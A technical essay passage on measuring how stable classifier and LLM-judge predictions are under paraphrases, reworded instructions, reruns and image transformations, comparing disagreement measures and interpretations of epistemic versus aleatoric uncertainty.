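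Synonyms are riskier because few words are interchangeable in every sentence. Morris and colleagues studied two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its prediction. In one film review, "riveting" became "baffling" and "ride" became "motorbike". People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the 4 that the researchers required. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reports that such programs often succeeded by reversing the sentence's actual sentiment. TextFooler and GeneticAttack search for replacements that change the prediction, so they will find bad synonyms more often than random replacement would.

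Human raters can also miss a change in meaning if the question is vague. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two sentences "similar" because only a few words differ, even when the meaning has changed. They recommend asking directly whether the meaning has changed.

The usual automatic check compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers a network computes to represent words or sentences. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's minimum similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings then rose to about 4, while the share of sentiment predictions that TextFooler could change fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. Part of that fall occurred because TextFooler had fewer edits to choose from, but the old figures clearly overstated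 how easily a valid synonym changes a label.

A high similarity threshold works less well for full paraphrases, which replace most of the words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working system's check for rewritten instructions that had changed meaning. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and had a similarity of 0.96. The altered instructions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997 and the 15 faithful rewrites between 0.869 and 0.993, so no threshold could separate them. In Frias's examples, a reversal typically shared about 72% of its words with the original, and a faithful full restatement about 6%. Raising the threshold may therefore remove good paraphrases before reversals.

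Embedding similarity can also rate a negated sentence as closer to the original than one with a minor wording change. In one example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gives a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gives 0.98. Some embeddings do better. With word overlap held equal, the two strongest that Frias tested separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, but the test sets had only ten pairs of each type per task, all labelled by one person.

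Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back again, which changes its wording without anyone writing a paraphrase. The obvious danger is that slang and insults may come back as milder standard words. A two-way entailment check suits back-translation better than a similarity check does. It uses a model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another, and requires each sentence to follow from the other. "I will hurt you" implies "I may hurt you", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the check should reject the softened threat. The check is less suited to insults, because removing one can leave the factual claim almost unchanged, as when "The shop shuts at six, you moron" becomes "The shop shuts at six".

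Entailment models also make mistakes. The one Frias tried had an AUROC of 0.83 on the first set of instructions and 0.53, close to guessing, on a second set written separately. The second set had only 40 pairs, so 0.53 is a rough estimate. There is even less evidence on back-translation, and no good figure for how often it changes a toxicity label.

Paraphrases by a large language model are the most varied and the hardest to check. The model may soften rude text even when it is told to keep the tone, and a check on meaning can miss this. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) builds a dataset of hateful sentences paired with deliberately polite rewrites, and counts the two as having the same meaning if their similarity is above 0.70. For a toxicity classifier, the two sentences in each successful pair have opposite labels.

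The tester should therefore have human raters check that a paraphrase keeps both the label and the meaning of the original comment. Some raters each label one version without seeing the other, and different raters compare the meaning of the two versions. The tester keeps a paraphrase only if it passes both checks. As with photographs, some raters should judge the unaltered comment again to give a baseline.

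### Rewording the item, rewording the instruction, and rerunning

A language model can classify text if its prompt contains an instruction, such as "Say whether this comment is a threat", followed by the comment. Its answer may change because the comment was reworded, because the instruction was reworded, or because the model randomly sampled a different answer. The temperature setting controls this randomness, and at zero the model should always pick its most probable next word.

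Temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same verdict every time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 prompts ten times, with identical inputs and a temperature of zero. The average flip rate was 6.4%, and 80% of the prompts got the same verdict in all ten runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two models on 29 tasks at a temperature of 1. Many tasks had no flips, but one had a flip rate of 56% with one model. A tester who reworded the comments once and counted the changed verdicts would have mistaken some of this randomness for sensitivity to wording.

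Separating the causes requires changing one thing at a time:

| Cause to measure | Comment | Instruction | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Many identical reruns at the temperature used in practice |
| Wording of the comment | Checked paraphrases | Unchanged | Temperature zero, with reruns of the original as a baseline |
| Wording of the instruction | Unchanged | Checked rewrites | Temperature zero, with reruns of the original as a baseline |

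Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, apply this method to instructions. They measure how often verdicts change when the instructions are reworded, then subtract how often verdicts change when the same instructions are run again. The subtraction works for an average over many items. For a single comment, the tester needs to run each wording several times to see whether verdicts differ more between wordings than between runs of the same wording. If the model reports the probability of each possible answer, the tester can compare those probabilities instead and avoid the randomness of sampling an answer.

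A tester who means to change only an instruction's wording can also change its content. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) combines four instructions with reworded questions, and it also uses 30 paraphrases of each question. Three of the instructions ask for a short answer. The fourth tells the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain, so the model may answer differently because it is following that instruction. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, found that adding a definition of hate speech changed up to 28% of predictions without consistently improving them. Those changes don't measure sensitivity to paraphrase either, because a definition adds information.

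### How often verdicts change

The most direct evidence on moderation is in *Guarding the Meaning*, where Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models, which are classifiers that check whether a chatbot's response is safe. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, paraphrased the responses and then removed the paraphrases it judged to have a different meaning. The table gives the percentage of responses for which at least one paraphrase changed the label, grouped by the safety probability of the original.

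| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0–0.25) | Ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| LLaMA Guard, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

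Confidently safe labels hardly ever changed, while confidently unsafe ones changed for at least a third of the responses. Pinneri and Louizos regard the flips in the confident groups as serious failures of the guard models. But the paraphrasing model may have softened the unsafe responses, in which case some of the new "safe" labels were correct. This is hard to rule out because the same small model wrote and checked the paraphrases. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that the unsafe group was small for some models.

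A classifier's prediction can change even when a paraphrase preserves the correct label. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety probability of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. The second sentence adds that the conversation was unsafe, so the meanings differ slightly, but both are safe refusals and the label should not have changed.

Unusual styles had a much larger effect. When the paraphrases imitated Shakespeare, legal language, melodrama or pirates, the flip figure for confidently safe responses rose from 0.25% to 6.5% for the larger LLaMA Guard and from 0.06% to 18.9% for the larger Granite Guardian. Using these styles is the closest equivalent in the study to increasing the strength of a rotation. Training the two models to give consistent scores on ordinary paraphrases raised the figures further, to 10.0% and 26.9%, although flips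 among confidently unsafe responses fell.

Weng and colleagues have the most carefully checked rewrites for judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. Their judges read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then decide whether the agent behaved safely. The researchers changed the policy's sentence structure, its vocabulary or the position of its exceptions. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved six features, such as the policy's scope and the strength of its obligations. On the first attempt, 97% of the rewrites passed, and the researchers replaced the rest.

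After subtracting the changes on identical reruns, Weng and colleagues found that rewrites changed 3.6% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The largest effect of a single kind of rewrite was 10.4%, for Gemini, although the abstract gives a maximum of 9.1%. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7 to 9% of its verdicts after a rewrite, but it also changed 6.8% on identical reruns, and the remaining 1.1% could be chance. The larger GPT-5.6-sol changed no more verdicts after rewrites than on identical reruns. Different judges mostly changed their verdicts on different cases, which suggests that the instability comes largely from the model rather than the case.

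A judge that ignored the policy would pass this test perfectly, so Weng and colleagues also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one. That changed 32 to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. These figures show a much larger reaction to real changes than to cosmetic ones, although Weng and colleagues call the two comparable in their abstract. The judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did worse on this kind of control. When the researchers reversed the grading criterion, it reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's.

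There is much weaker evidence on rewording the text that a judge grades than on rewording its instruction. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested four judges on three sets of ten texts. On two of the sets, the judges did worst after changes to the layout that left the words the same. The lowest score after paraphrasing was four essays out of ten, for Gemini 2.5 Pro grading school essays from 1 to 6. The score measures agreement with the expected grade, so the judge may also have misgraded some of the other six in their original wording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five families of models gave the same moral verdict for at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs. With so few pairs, the uncertainty is about 20 percentage points either way.

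### Whether disagreement between paraphrases predicts errors

Whether wrong verdicts flip more often than right ones depends on the change. Two studies, neither of which used paraphrases, found opposite results. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) swapped the order in which four judges saw two answers. The judges' original choice was correct for 60 to 69% of the pairs with a stable verdict, and for 47 to 51% of the pairs without one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) added misleading cues to the prompt, and the odds of a flip were 1.54 times as high for right verdicts as for wrong ones. Most of those cues favour the worse answer or count against the better one, so they can only overturn a correct choice.

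Work on paraphrases as a measure of uncertainty mostly concerns open-ended questions, which have no fixed list of labels. Yang and Chen (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, put several versions of a question to a model and use the similarity of its answers as a confidence score. They report better calibration than their baseline. *SPUQ* (2024) combines several changes in a single score. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), it rewrites the question, inserts dummy tokens, rewrites the general instruction and varies the temperature. Such a score may predict errors, but the user can't tell from it which change caused the disagreement.

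*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares paraphrasing a question with rerunning it unchanged. Both methods use six answers per question, either all from the original wording or one from each of six paraphrases. The paper reports that, on two sets of 1,000 questions, paraphrasing gives a better measure of uncertainty without reducing accuracy. It uses the word "calibration", but its measure is the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones, which tests ranking.

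In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement between a model's answers to five paraphrases at temperature zero and, separately, between five random answers to one wording. On trivia questions, disagreement between paraphrases predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.71 for Llama 3 8B and 0.76 for Gemma 3 27B. Disagreement between random answers had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.64, so paraphrasing was better only for Gemma.

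On school mathematics problems, the AUROC for paraphrasing fell to 0.52 for Llama and 0.33 for Gemma. A value below 0.5 means that correct answers varied more than wrong ones. The marking method may be partly responsible, because it counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference, and a single digit can make an arithmetic answer wrong. Taparia and colleagues also describe an error that rephrasing would not have exposed, in which a model consistently named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first.

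Cox and colleagues call the disagreement between paraphrases epistemic uncertainty, while Taparia and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity in the question. Their calculations are similar, but they use different names because they start from different definitions.

Neither of these experiments compares paraphrasing with the probability the model gives its own answer (MSP). *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) compares a score for panels of judges with MSP. The score combines the panel's uncertainty, the mismatch between its members and their sensitivity to changes such as a new answer order or a stricter grading rule. It had a higher AUROC than MSP for finding wrong majority verdicts on all five datasets, for example 0.79 against 0.69 on multiple-choice questions. However, its gain over the best simple alternative on each dataset was only 0.004 to 0.029.

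The sensitivity part of this score is also indirect. Ba and colleagues estimate the effect of each change once for the whole dataset, then calculate how far it would move the verdict on a given item. The result depends on how strongly the panel prefers one answer, and is largest when that preference is weak. An item's sensitivity is therefore mostly another measure of the panel's confidence, and the comparison does not show whether the flips observed on that item would add any information.

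## Turning the predictions into a measure of disagreement

For each view, the classifier gives a label and usually a probability for each class. Any formula that reduces these to a single number loses information, and two formulas can rank the same pair of photographs in opposite orders. The same formulas apply to sentences, but if a language model returns only a label, the tester can use only formulas based on labels.

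In the formulas, $p_0$ is the list of class probabilities for the unaltered input, $p_k$ is the list for the $k$-th of $K$ views, and $p_k(y)$ is the probability of class $y$ in that list. The original label, $\hat y$, is the class with the highest probability in $p_0$.

### Counting labels

Label stability is the share of views that keep the original label. It uses only the predicted labels, so it doesn't measure how far the probabilities moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.51 in the probability of "benign" doesn't change it, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 lowers it because the label flips.

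It also ignores which labels the flipped views received. Suppose seven of ten views keep the label "mole". The other three may all say "melanoma", or they may give three different diagnoses, and label stability is 0.7 either way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, used a measure that separates the two cases, the entropy of the votes. Entropy describes how evenly a distribution is spread. It is 0 when one option has everything and 1 bit for an even split between two. If $f_y$ is the share of views with label $y$,

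$$H_{\text{vote}}=-\sum_y f_y\log_2 f_y .$$

If a classifier labels seven of ten views benign and three melanoma, the vote entropy is 0.88 bits. If those three views instead get three different diagnoses, none of them benign, it is 1.36 bits. Wang and colleagues calculated vote entropy for every pixel of a segmented brain scan. Its weakness is that it leaves out the original prediction. If the classifier labels the original image benign and all ten views malignant, vote entropy is 0, the same as for perfect agreement, even though every view changed the prediction.

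Some agreement scores compare predictions with a label other than the original one. *MIRA* (2026), a method for adapting a classifier to new data, uses the top class in the averaged prediction. If the original label is benign but malignant is the top class in eight of ten views and in the average, agreement is 0.8 by that rule, while label stability is 0.2.

### Measuring how far the probabilities moved

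Kalita and Singh combined label stability with the mean change in top-class confidence:

$$D_{\text{top}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\max_y p_0(y)-\max_y p_k(y)\right| .$$

This compares the highest probability before and after the transformation, whichever class has it. If the probabilities of benign and malignant go from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.40 and 0.60, the label flips but $D_{\text{top}}$ is zero. Following the original class instead repairs this:

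$$D_{\text{orig}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|p_0(\hat y)-p_k(\hat y)\right| .$$

In the example, the probability of benign fell by 0.20. With three or more classes, however, even $D_{\text{orig}}$ can miss a flip. Suppose the probabilities go from 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 to 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05. The original class still has 0.40, but the second class now wins. Total variation distance covers this case because it compares every class:

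$$D_{\text{TV}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac12\sum_y\left|p_0(y)-p_k(y)\right| .$$

Here it is 0.25, and it is zero only if no probability changed in any view. With two classes, it equals $D_{\text{orig}}$.

Total variation distance can be much larger than the change in top-class confidence. Kalita and Singh built a deliberately erratic CIFAR-10 classifier by leaving on 90% dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. It kept its label in only a quarter of the views. Their published scores imply a mean change in top-class confidence of about 0.30 and a total variation distance of about 0.56. For ordinary networks, the repairs made little difference to how well their combined score ranked errors.

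Another common choice is the variance of the original class's probability around its average over the views, $\bar p(\hat y)$:

$$V=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_k(\hat y)-\bar p(\hat y)\right)^2 .$$

Like vote entropy, variance is zero if all the views give the same new answer. It also reveals little about the pattern of disagreement. Suppose four of eight views give a benign probability of 0.80 and four give 0.40. The average is 0.60, the variance is 0.04, and half the views are classified as malignant. If six views give 0.60, one gives 1.00 and one gives 0.20, the average and variance are the same, but only one view is classified as malignant. Wang and colleagues preferred entropy because variance poorly represents predictions that form separate clusters.

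All the measures based on probabilities depend on how confident the classifier generally is. Kalita and Singh trained the last layer of one network for only 50 steps. It classified 79% of the pictures correctly, but its average confidence was only 26%. It flipped more often than a fully trained version (9.1% of views against 5.7%), yet it is more stable when judged by probabilities, because its total variation distance works out lower (about 0.035 against 0.059).

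### Separating disagreement from shared doubt

Views can agree with each other and still all be unsure. Three entropy measures separate this shared doubt from disagreement. For a list of probabilities $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

The entropy of the averaged prediction, $H(\bar p)$, is the total. The average entropy of the single predictions, $\frac1K\sum_k H(p_k)$, is the doubt within the views. The mutual information across views is the difference:

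$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k).$$

Take the invented photographs A and B again, now with four views each: benign gets 0.60 on every view of A, and 0.95 on two views of B and 0.25 on the other two. Both averages are 0.60, so the total entropy is the same:

$$H(\bar p)=-0.60\log_2 0.60-0.40\log_2 0.40=0.442+0.529=0.971\text{ bits}.$$

Each view of A has this same entropy, so the average entropy is also 0.971 and the mutual information is 0. For B, a prediction of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.286 bits and a prediction of 0.25 has 0.811. Their average is 0.549, which leaves

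$$I_B=0.971-0.549=0.422\text{ bits}.$$

If the classifier also gives both unaltered photographs a probability of 0.60, the measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Label stability | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean change in top-class confidence | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean change in the original class's probability (here equal to total variation distance) | 0 | 0.35 |
| Variance of the original class's probability | 0 | 0.1225 |
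| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.971 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Average entropy of the single predictions | 0.971 bits | 0.549 bits |
| Mutual information across views | 0 bits | 0.422 bits |

The entropy of the averaged prediction does not distinguish A from B. The average entropy of the individual predictions is higher for A, although only B's views disagree. *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) averages the entropy of 50 predictions per case, made under strong alterations, to compare the robustness of several models. But a model can get a high average simply by being unsure on every view.

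Mutual information measures only the disagreement between views, but it can be high even when the predicted label never changes. If two views give benign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51, the label stays the same and mutual information is 0.27 bits. If they give 0.51 and 0.49, the labels differ but mutual information is only about 0.0003 bits. Mutual information also gives more weight to changes in probability near 0 or 1. Two views at 0.50 and 0.60 produce 0.007 bits, while two at 0.89 and 0.99 have the same variance but produce 0.037 bits. In the second pair, the probability of malignant differs by a factor of eleven.

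Mutual information depends on the scale of the probabilities, so it is hard to compare between models. Halving all of B's logits would leave every label unchanged but cut its mutual information from 0.42 to about 0.16 bits. The value also depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, which Wang and colleagues used, 0.42 bits becomes 0.29 nats.

The same formula works for any set of predictions, so you can't tell from the result alone what caused the disagreement. *MIRA*, for example, leaves the input unchanged and applies the formula to predictions made after small random changes to the weights of the classifier's last layer. *VALUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) treats mutual information across altered inputs as epistemic uncertainty, while Wang and colleagues describe their own measure of disagreement between views as aleatoric uncertainty.

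Both of those papers concern segmentation, where each pixel gets its own value and the user has to combine the values into a score for the whole image. Kahl and colleagues found that adding up the values gave higher scores to larger objects. A classifier that assigns one label to the whole image avoids this step.

### How many views to run

A test with only a few views can easily miss an unstable prediction. Suppose a view drawn at random from the permitted range has a 10% chance of flipping the label. If the draws are independent, the prediction will look perfectly stable across $K$ views with probability $0.9^K$, which is 53% for six views and 4% for thirty.

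If none of six views flips the label, the true flip probability could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. With thirty views and no flips, it could be up to about 10%. Label stability can take only seven values with six views, so many photographs will tie.

Probabilities give more information per view than labels do, because they show a fall from 0.60 to 0.52 even when the label stays the same. But measures based on them also need enough views. With a single view, variance and mutual information are always zero. With $K$ independent random views, the variance formula gives on average $(K-1)/K$ of the true value, which is five sixths for six views, and mutual information also tends to be too low. Scores from six views are therefore not directly comparable with scores from thirty.

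Wang and colleagues found that a majority vote over the views improved segmentation accuracy up to about 20 views for two-dimensional scans and 40 for three-dimensional ones. Those numbers may be too small for measuring the flip rate, because the majority label can settle before the flip rate is precise. With 20 views and a true flip probability of 10%, the standard error of the measured flip rate is nearly 7 percentage points.

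### Fixed lists and random draws

The figures of 53% and 4% hold only if the draws are random and independent. Wang and colleagues drew this way when they segmented fetal brains. For each view, they randomly chose a rotation angle, a scale between 0.8 and 1.2, and whether to mirror the image, then added random noise. They allowed every angle because a fetus can lie in any direction.

Kahl and colleagues used a fixed list of changes for their three-dimensional scans. There are eight ways to mirror such a scan, counting the unmirrored original, and they ran each with and without noise, for 16 runs. These eight orientations are the complete set, so running them again adds nothing unless the model itself behaves randomly. If one of the seven altered orientations flips the label, the flip rate for mirroring is exactly one in seven, with no sampling error. That rate doesn't estimate how often a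 seven-degree rotation would flip the label.

Testing many similar settings can hide disagreement. Thirty brightness levels between 1.05 and 1.10 times the original are nearly the same test repeated thirty times, so the predictions may all agree even if a slightly darker picture would flip the label.

The tester also has to check whether the versions being compared include the unaltered input. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* uses six versions of each image: the original, two mirror images, and rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If a classifier were tested on the same six, label stability could never fall below one sixth, because the original's label always matches itself. The six versions omit two of a square's eight symmetries, the reflections across its diagonals, although the paper describes them as covering the symmetries of a square.

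Software may combine fixed and random views. By default, *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.inference_time_augmentation*, from the open-source library lightning-uq-box, uses the unaltered image, two fixed mirror images and one image with a random colour change. Repeating the test would vary only the colour change, so the other three results would stay the same.

### Reporting each transformation before pooling

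Even with many random views, the pooled result depends on the mix of transformations. Suppose a classifier's label for a photograph changes under every rotation but never when the brightness changes. Label stability is then 0.8 for two rotations and eight brightness changes, but 0.2 for eight rotations and two brightness changes.

Similar average flip rates can also have different causes. The flip rate averaged over Kalita and Singh's six transformations was 8.7% on CIFAR-10 and 7.7% on retinal scans. JPEG compression caused more of the CIFAR-10 flips than any other transformation, while noise and blur caused most of the flips on the scans. The retinal average includes the two-degree rotation that left every scan unchanged. Without that rotation, the average rises to 9.3%.

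The tester should therefore report each transformation's flip rate before pooling the results. Mutual information within each transformation can miss disagreement between transformations. Suppose B's two predictions of 0.95 come from brightness changes and its two predictions of 0.25 come from rotations. Each pair agrees, so mutual information is 0 for brightness and 0 for rotation, although it is 0.42 bits for all four views together. Reporting the average prediction for each transformation, 0.95 for brightness and 0.25 for rotation, shows the difference.

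An early benchmark handled transformations separately in this way. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-P, a collection of image sequences with more than 30 frames each. They made the sequences from ImageNet photographs using ten kinds of change, including rotation, brightness, blur and noise. In one kind, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is

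$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf 1\left[\hat y(x^{(i)}_j)\ne \hat y(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\right],$$

where $x^{(i)}_j$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$. The formula compares each frame with the one before it. Noise sequences are an exception, because their frames have no natural order, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compared each noisy frame with the clean first one.

The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose the label changes only once in a sequence of 31 frames, at frame 11. Only one of the 30 comparisons between neighbouring frames shows a change (3.3%), but 21 of the 30 later frames have a different label from the first frame (70%). *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes the resulting score as specific to ImageNet-P's sequences. For separate views of one photograph, the noise version is the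 right one to use, and it equals one minus label stability averaged over the photographs.

Hendrycks and Dietterich calculated the flip probability for each kind of change, divided it by AlexNet's and called the ratio the flip rate. The mean flip rate is the average of the ten ratios. A mean flip rate of 0.5 means that a network's predictions flipped about half as often as AlexNet's, not that they flipped on half the views. They avoided using the predicted probabilities directly because networks differ in calibration.

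### The procedure and its cost

For one input, with the transformations and their ranges already fixed, the steps are:

1. Run the classifier on the unaltered input and save its label and all its probabilities.
2. For each transformation, draw the planned number of strengths at random from its range. For a fixed list such as mirror images, use each altered version once.
3. Run the classifier on every view. Save the probabilities, the transformation and its strength.
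4. For each transformation, calculate the flip rate, the mean total variation distance from the original prediction and the average prediction.
5. Pool the results, giving each transformation the same total weight unless there is a reason to prefer another mix. Use the same weights for label stability, the averaged prediction and the average entropy, then subtract to get mutual information.
6. Report the results for each transformation next to the pooled ones, with the weights, the number of views and the base of the logarithm.

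If transformation $m$ has $n_m$ views, testing an input takes $1+\sum_m n_m$ model runs. Four transformations with eight views each take 33 runs, compared with one for an ordinary prediction. All the measures use the same saved outputs, so calculating several requires no further runs.

Prediction time can grow faster than the number of runs. On a laptop graphics card, Kalita and Singh's seven runs per picture took between 7.9 and 15.2 times as long as a single prediction. The slowdown was largest for MobileNetV2, a small network, probably because preparing the altered pictures took up a larger share of its time.

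## Whether disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty

Photograph B had a mutual information of 0.42 bits across its four views. Researchers disagree about what kind of uncertainty this number measures. If the uncertainty is epistemic, training on more photographs of similar lesions should reduce it. If it is aleatoric, more training photographs won't help, but a sharper picture or a biopsy might. If the number shows only that the classifier reacts to rotation, the clinic could train it on rotated copies of the photographs it already has.

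### Four interpretations of the spread

Ayhan and Berens called the spread across views aleatoric in 2018. Wang and colleagues then gave this interpretation a mathematical basis. In their model, a picture is one draw from the many that a scanner or camera could have produced of the same object:

$$X=T_\beta(X_0)+e .$$

Here $X_0$ is the underlying image in some fixed position, $\beta$ describes the rotation, shift or scaling applied to it, $e$ is noise, and $X$ is the image the network receives. Because $\beta$ and $e$ are unknown for any particular image, Wang and colleagues draw values from assumed distributions, use each draw to undo a possible transformation and noise, and run the network on the result. They call the spread of the resulting labels aleatoric, because it comes from chance features of the image while the network's weights stay fixed. For epistemic uncertainty they use dropout,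 which in effect changes the weights from run to run.

This interpretation is weaker for classification because Wang and colleagues assume in their model that $X$ and $X_0$ have the same class label, so not knowing the camera angle can't make the correct label uncertain. Even if the nurses held the camera at random angles, a classifier that had fully learned to ignore rotation would show no spread, so the network determines whether the angle affects the prediction.

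Hu, Worrall and colleagues (not the team that measured how much blur people tolerate) called the spread epistemic in 2019. According to Kahl and colleagues, neither side had offered quantitative evidence. The two sides were also giving different names to closely related quantities. If you treat each view's label as a prediction with probability 1, the average entropy of the single predictions is zero, so mutual information equals the vote entropy that Wang and colleagues use. Under the formula that Kahl and colleagues use for epistemic uncertainty, everything that Wang and colleagues call aleatoric would therefore be epistemic.

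Under a third interpretation, the epistemic uncertainty of a single trained network is zero by definition. Bhat, Pluim and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of uncertainty estimation techniques on false-positive reduction in liver lesion detection*, write a prediction as an average over both the network's weights and the transformations of the input. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the average entropy of predictions with the weights held fixed, and epistemic uncertainty as the rest of the total entropy. A single trained network has only one set of weights, so the aleatoric part equals the total and the epistemic part is zero for every image. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) likewise defines epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between the label and the model's weights, given the training data.

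This zero would be the same for any image, and for a network trained on ten photographs or a million, so it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. Varying the weights can also be uninformative. On an example CT slice from Bhat and colleagues, dropout produced an almost empty map of epistemic uncertainty, while five separately trained networks disagreed along the edges of the lesions.

Ziaee and Ovens (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation*, take the most cautious position. They use the same formulas for the mean and variance of predictions from dropout, ensembles and test-time augmentation (TTA). Under dropout, they take greater variance as a sign of greater model uncertainty. Under TTA, they say it indicates greater sensitivity to the selected transformations, which is all that the calculation itself can establish. They are inconsistent, though, because later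 in the same passage they write that TTA mainly captures data uncertainty introduced by the transformations.

Applied to photograph B, the four interpretations give the following results.

| Source | Number for photograph B | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Entropy of the votes: 1 bit | Aleatoric |
| Kahl and colleagues | Mutual information: 0.42 bits | Epistemic |
| | Average entropy of the single predictions: 0.55 bits | Aleatoric |
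| Bhat and colleagues | Entropy of the averaged prediction: 0.97 bits | Aleatoric, with an epistemic part of 0 |
| Ziaee and Ovens | Variance: 0.1225 | Sensitivity to the selected transformations |

### The argument that disagreement is epistemic

Kahl and colleagues give a derivation as well as a name. In their derivation, $T$ is a randomly chosen label-preserving transformation and $D$ is the training set.

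1. During training, the network sees transformed copies of each image in $D$, always with that image's label.
2. Suppose that training brings the loss down to zero. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the recorded label. A loss of zero therefore means a probability of 1 for that label on every view.
3. All views of a training image then get the same prediction, so the mutual information across views is zero for every image in $D$.
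4. If a new image has a mutual information above zero, it must differ in some way from the images in $D$.
5. If someone added the new image to the training set and retrained the network to zero loss, the disagreement on that image would disappear. More data would have removed it, so it was epistemic.

Kahl and colleagues use the average entropy of the individual predictions to measure the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. They present this as a hypothesis and then test it.

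The first difficulty comes from assuming zero loss, which removes learned ambiguity along with disagreement. If the network gives the recorded label a probability of 1 on every view, each prediction has zero entropy, so both the average entropy and the disagreement are zero on the training set. Retraining on the new image would therefore remove its average entropy as well as its disagreement. By the reasoning in step 5, both parts would then be epistemic, and none of the total uncertainty would be aleatoric.

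A weaker assumption avoids this. Suppose many training photographs look the same to the network, and dermatologists labelled half of them benign and half malignant. The lowest possible average loss on those photographs is then 1 bit, which the network reaches by giving both labels a probability of 0.5 on every view. Its predictions still don't vary between views, so mutual information is zero, but the average entropy is 1 bit, which correctly reflects the ambiguity. This assumption requires training labels that show the ambiguity. If each photograph has one label and looks different from the rest, a large network can memorise the labels, and the training loss then doesn't reward uncertain predictions.

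The argument also requires the test to use only transformations that the network was trained on. Step 3 fails for any others, because zero loss on upright photographs doesn't constrain the network's output on rotated ones. Kahl and colleagues met this requirement by drawing their test transformations from those used in training. A clinic that buys a classifier without its training records can't know whether its own test meets the requirement.

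Step 4 doesn't establish that an image is unusual, because every new patient's photograph differs from the training photographs, even an ordinary picture of a common mole. A positive value can therefore occur with a familiar kind of lesion, so identifying an unusual image requires comparing its value with typical values. Agreement also doesn't show that an image is familiar, because a network's predictions can agree on an image unlike any in its training data.

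Step 5 is wrong because memorising an image is not the same as learning about its kind. Suppose a photograph fits both diagnoses equally well, its label is chosen by coin toss, and the network is trained until it reproduces that label on every view. The disagreement on that photograph is gone, but the next equally ambiguous photograph is as hard as before. A fair test of whether training data reduce disagreement must use images of the same kind that the network has not been trained on.

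### Counterexamples

Disagreement can be zero when the network knows nothing about the input. Take any trained classifier $g$ and build a new one that averages its predictions on a picture and on the mirror image $m(x)$:

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\left[g(x)+g(m(x))\right].$$

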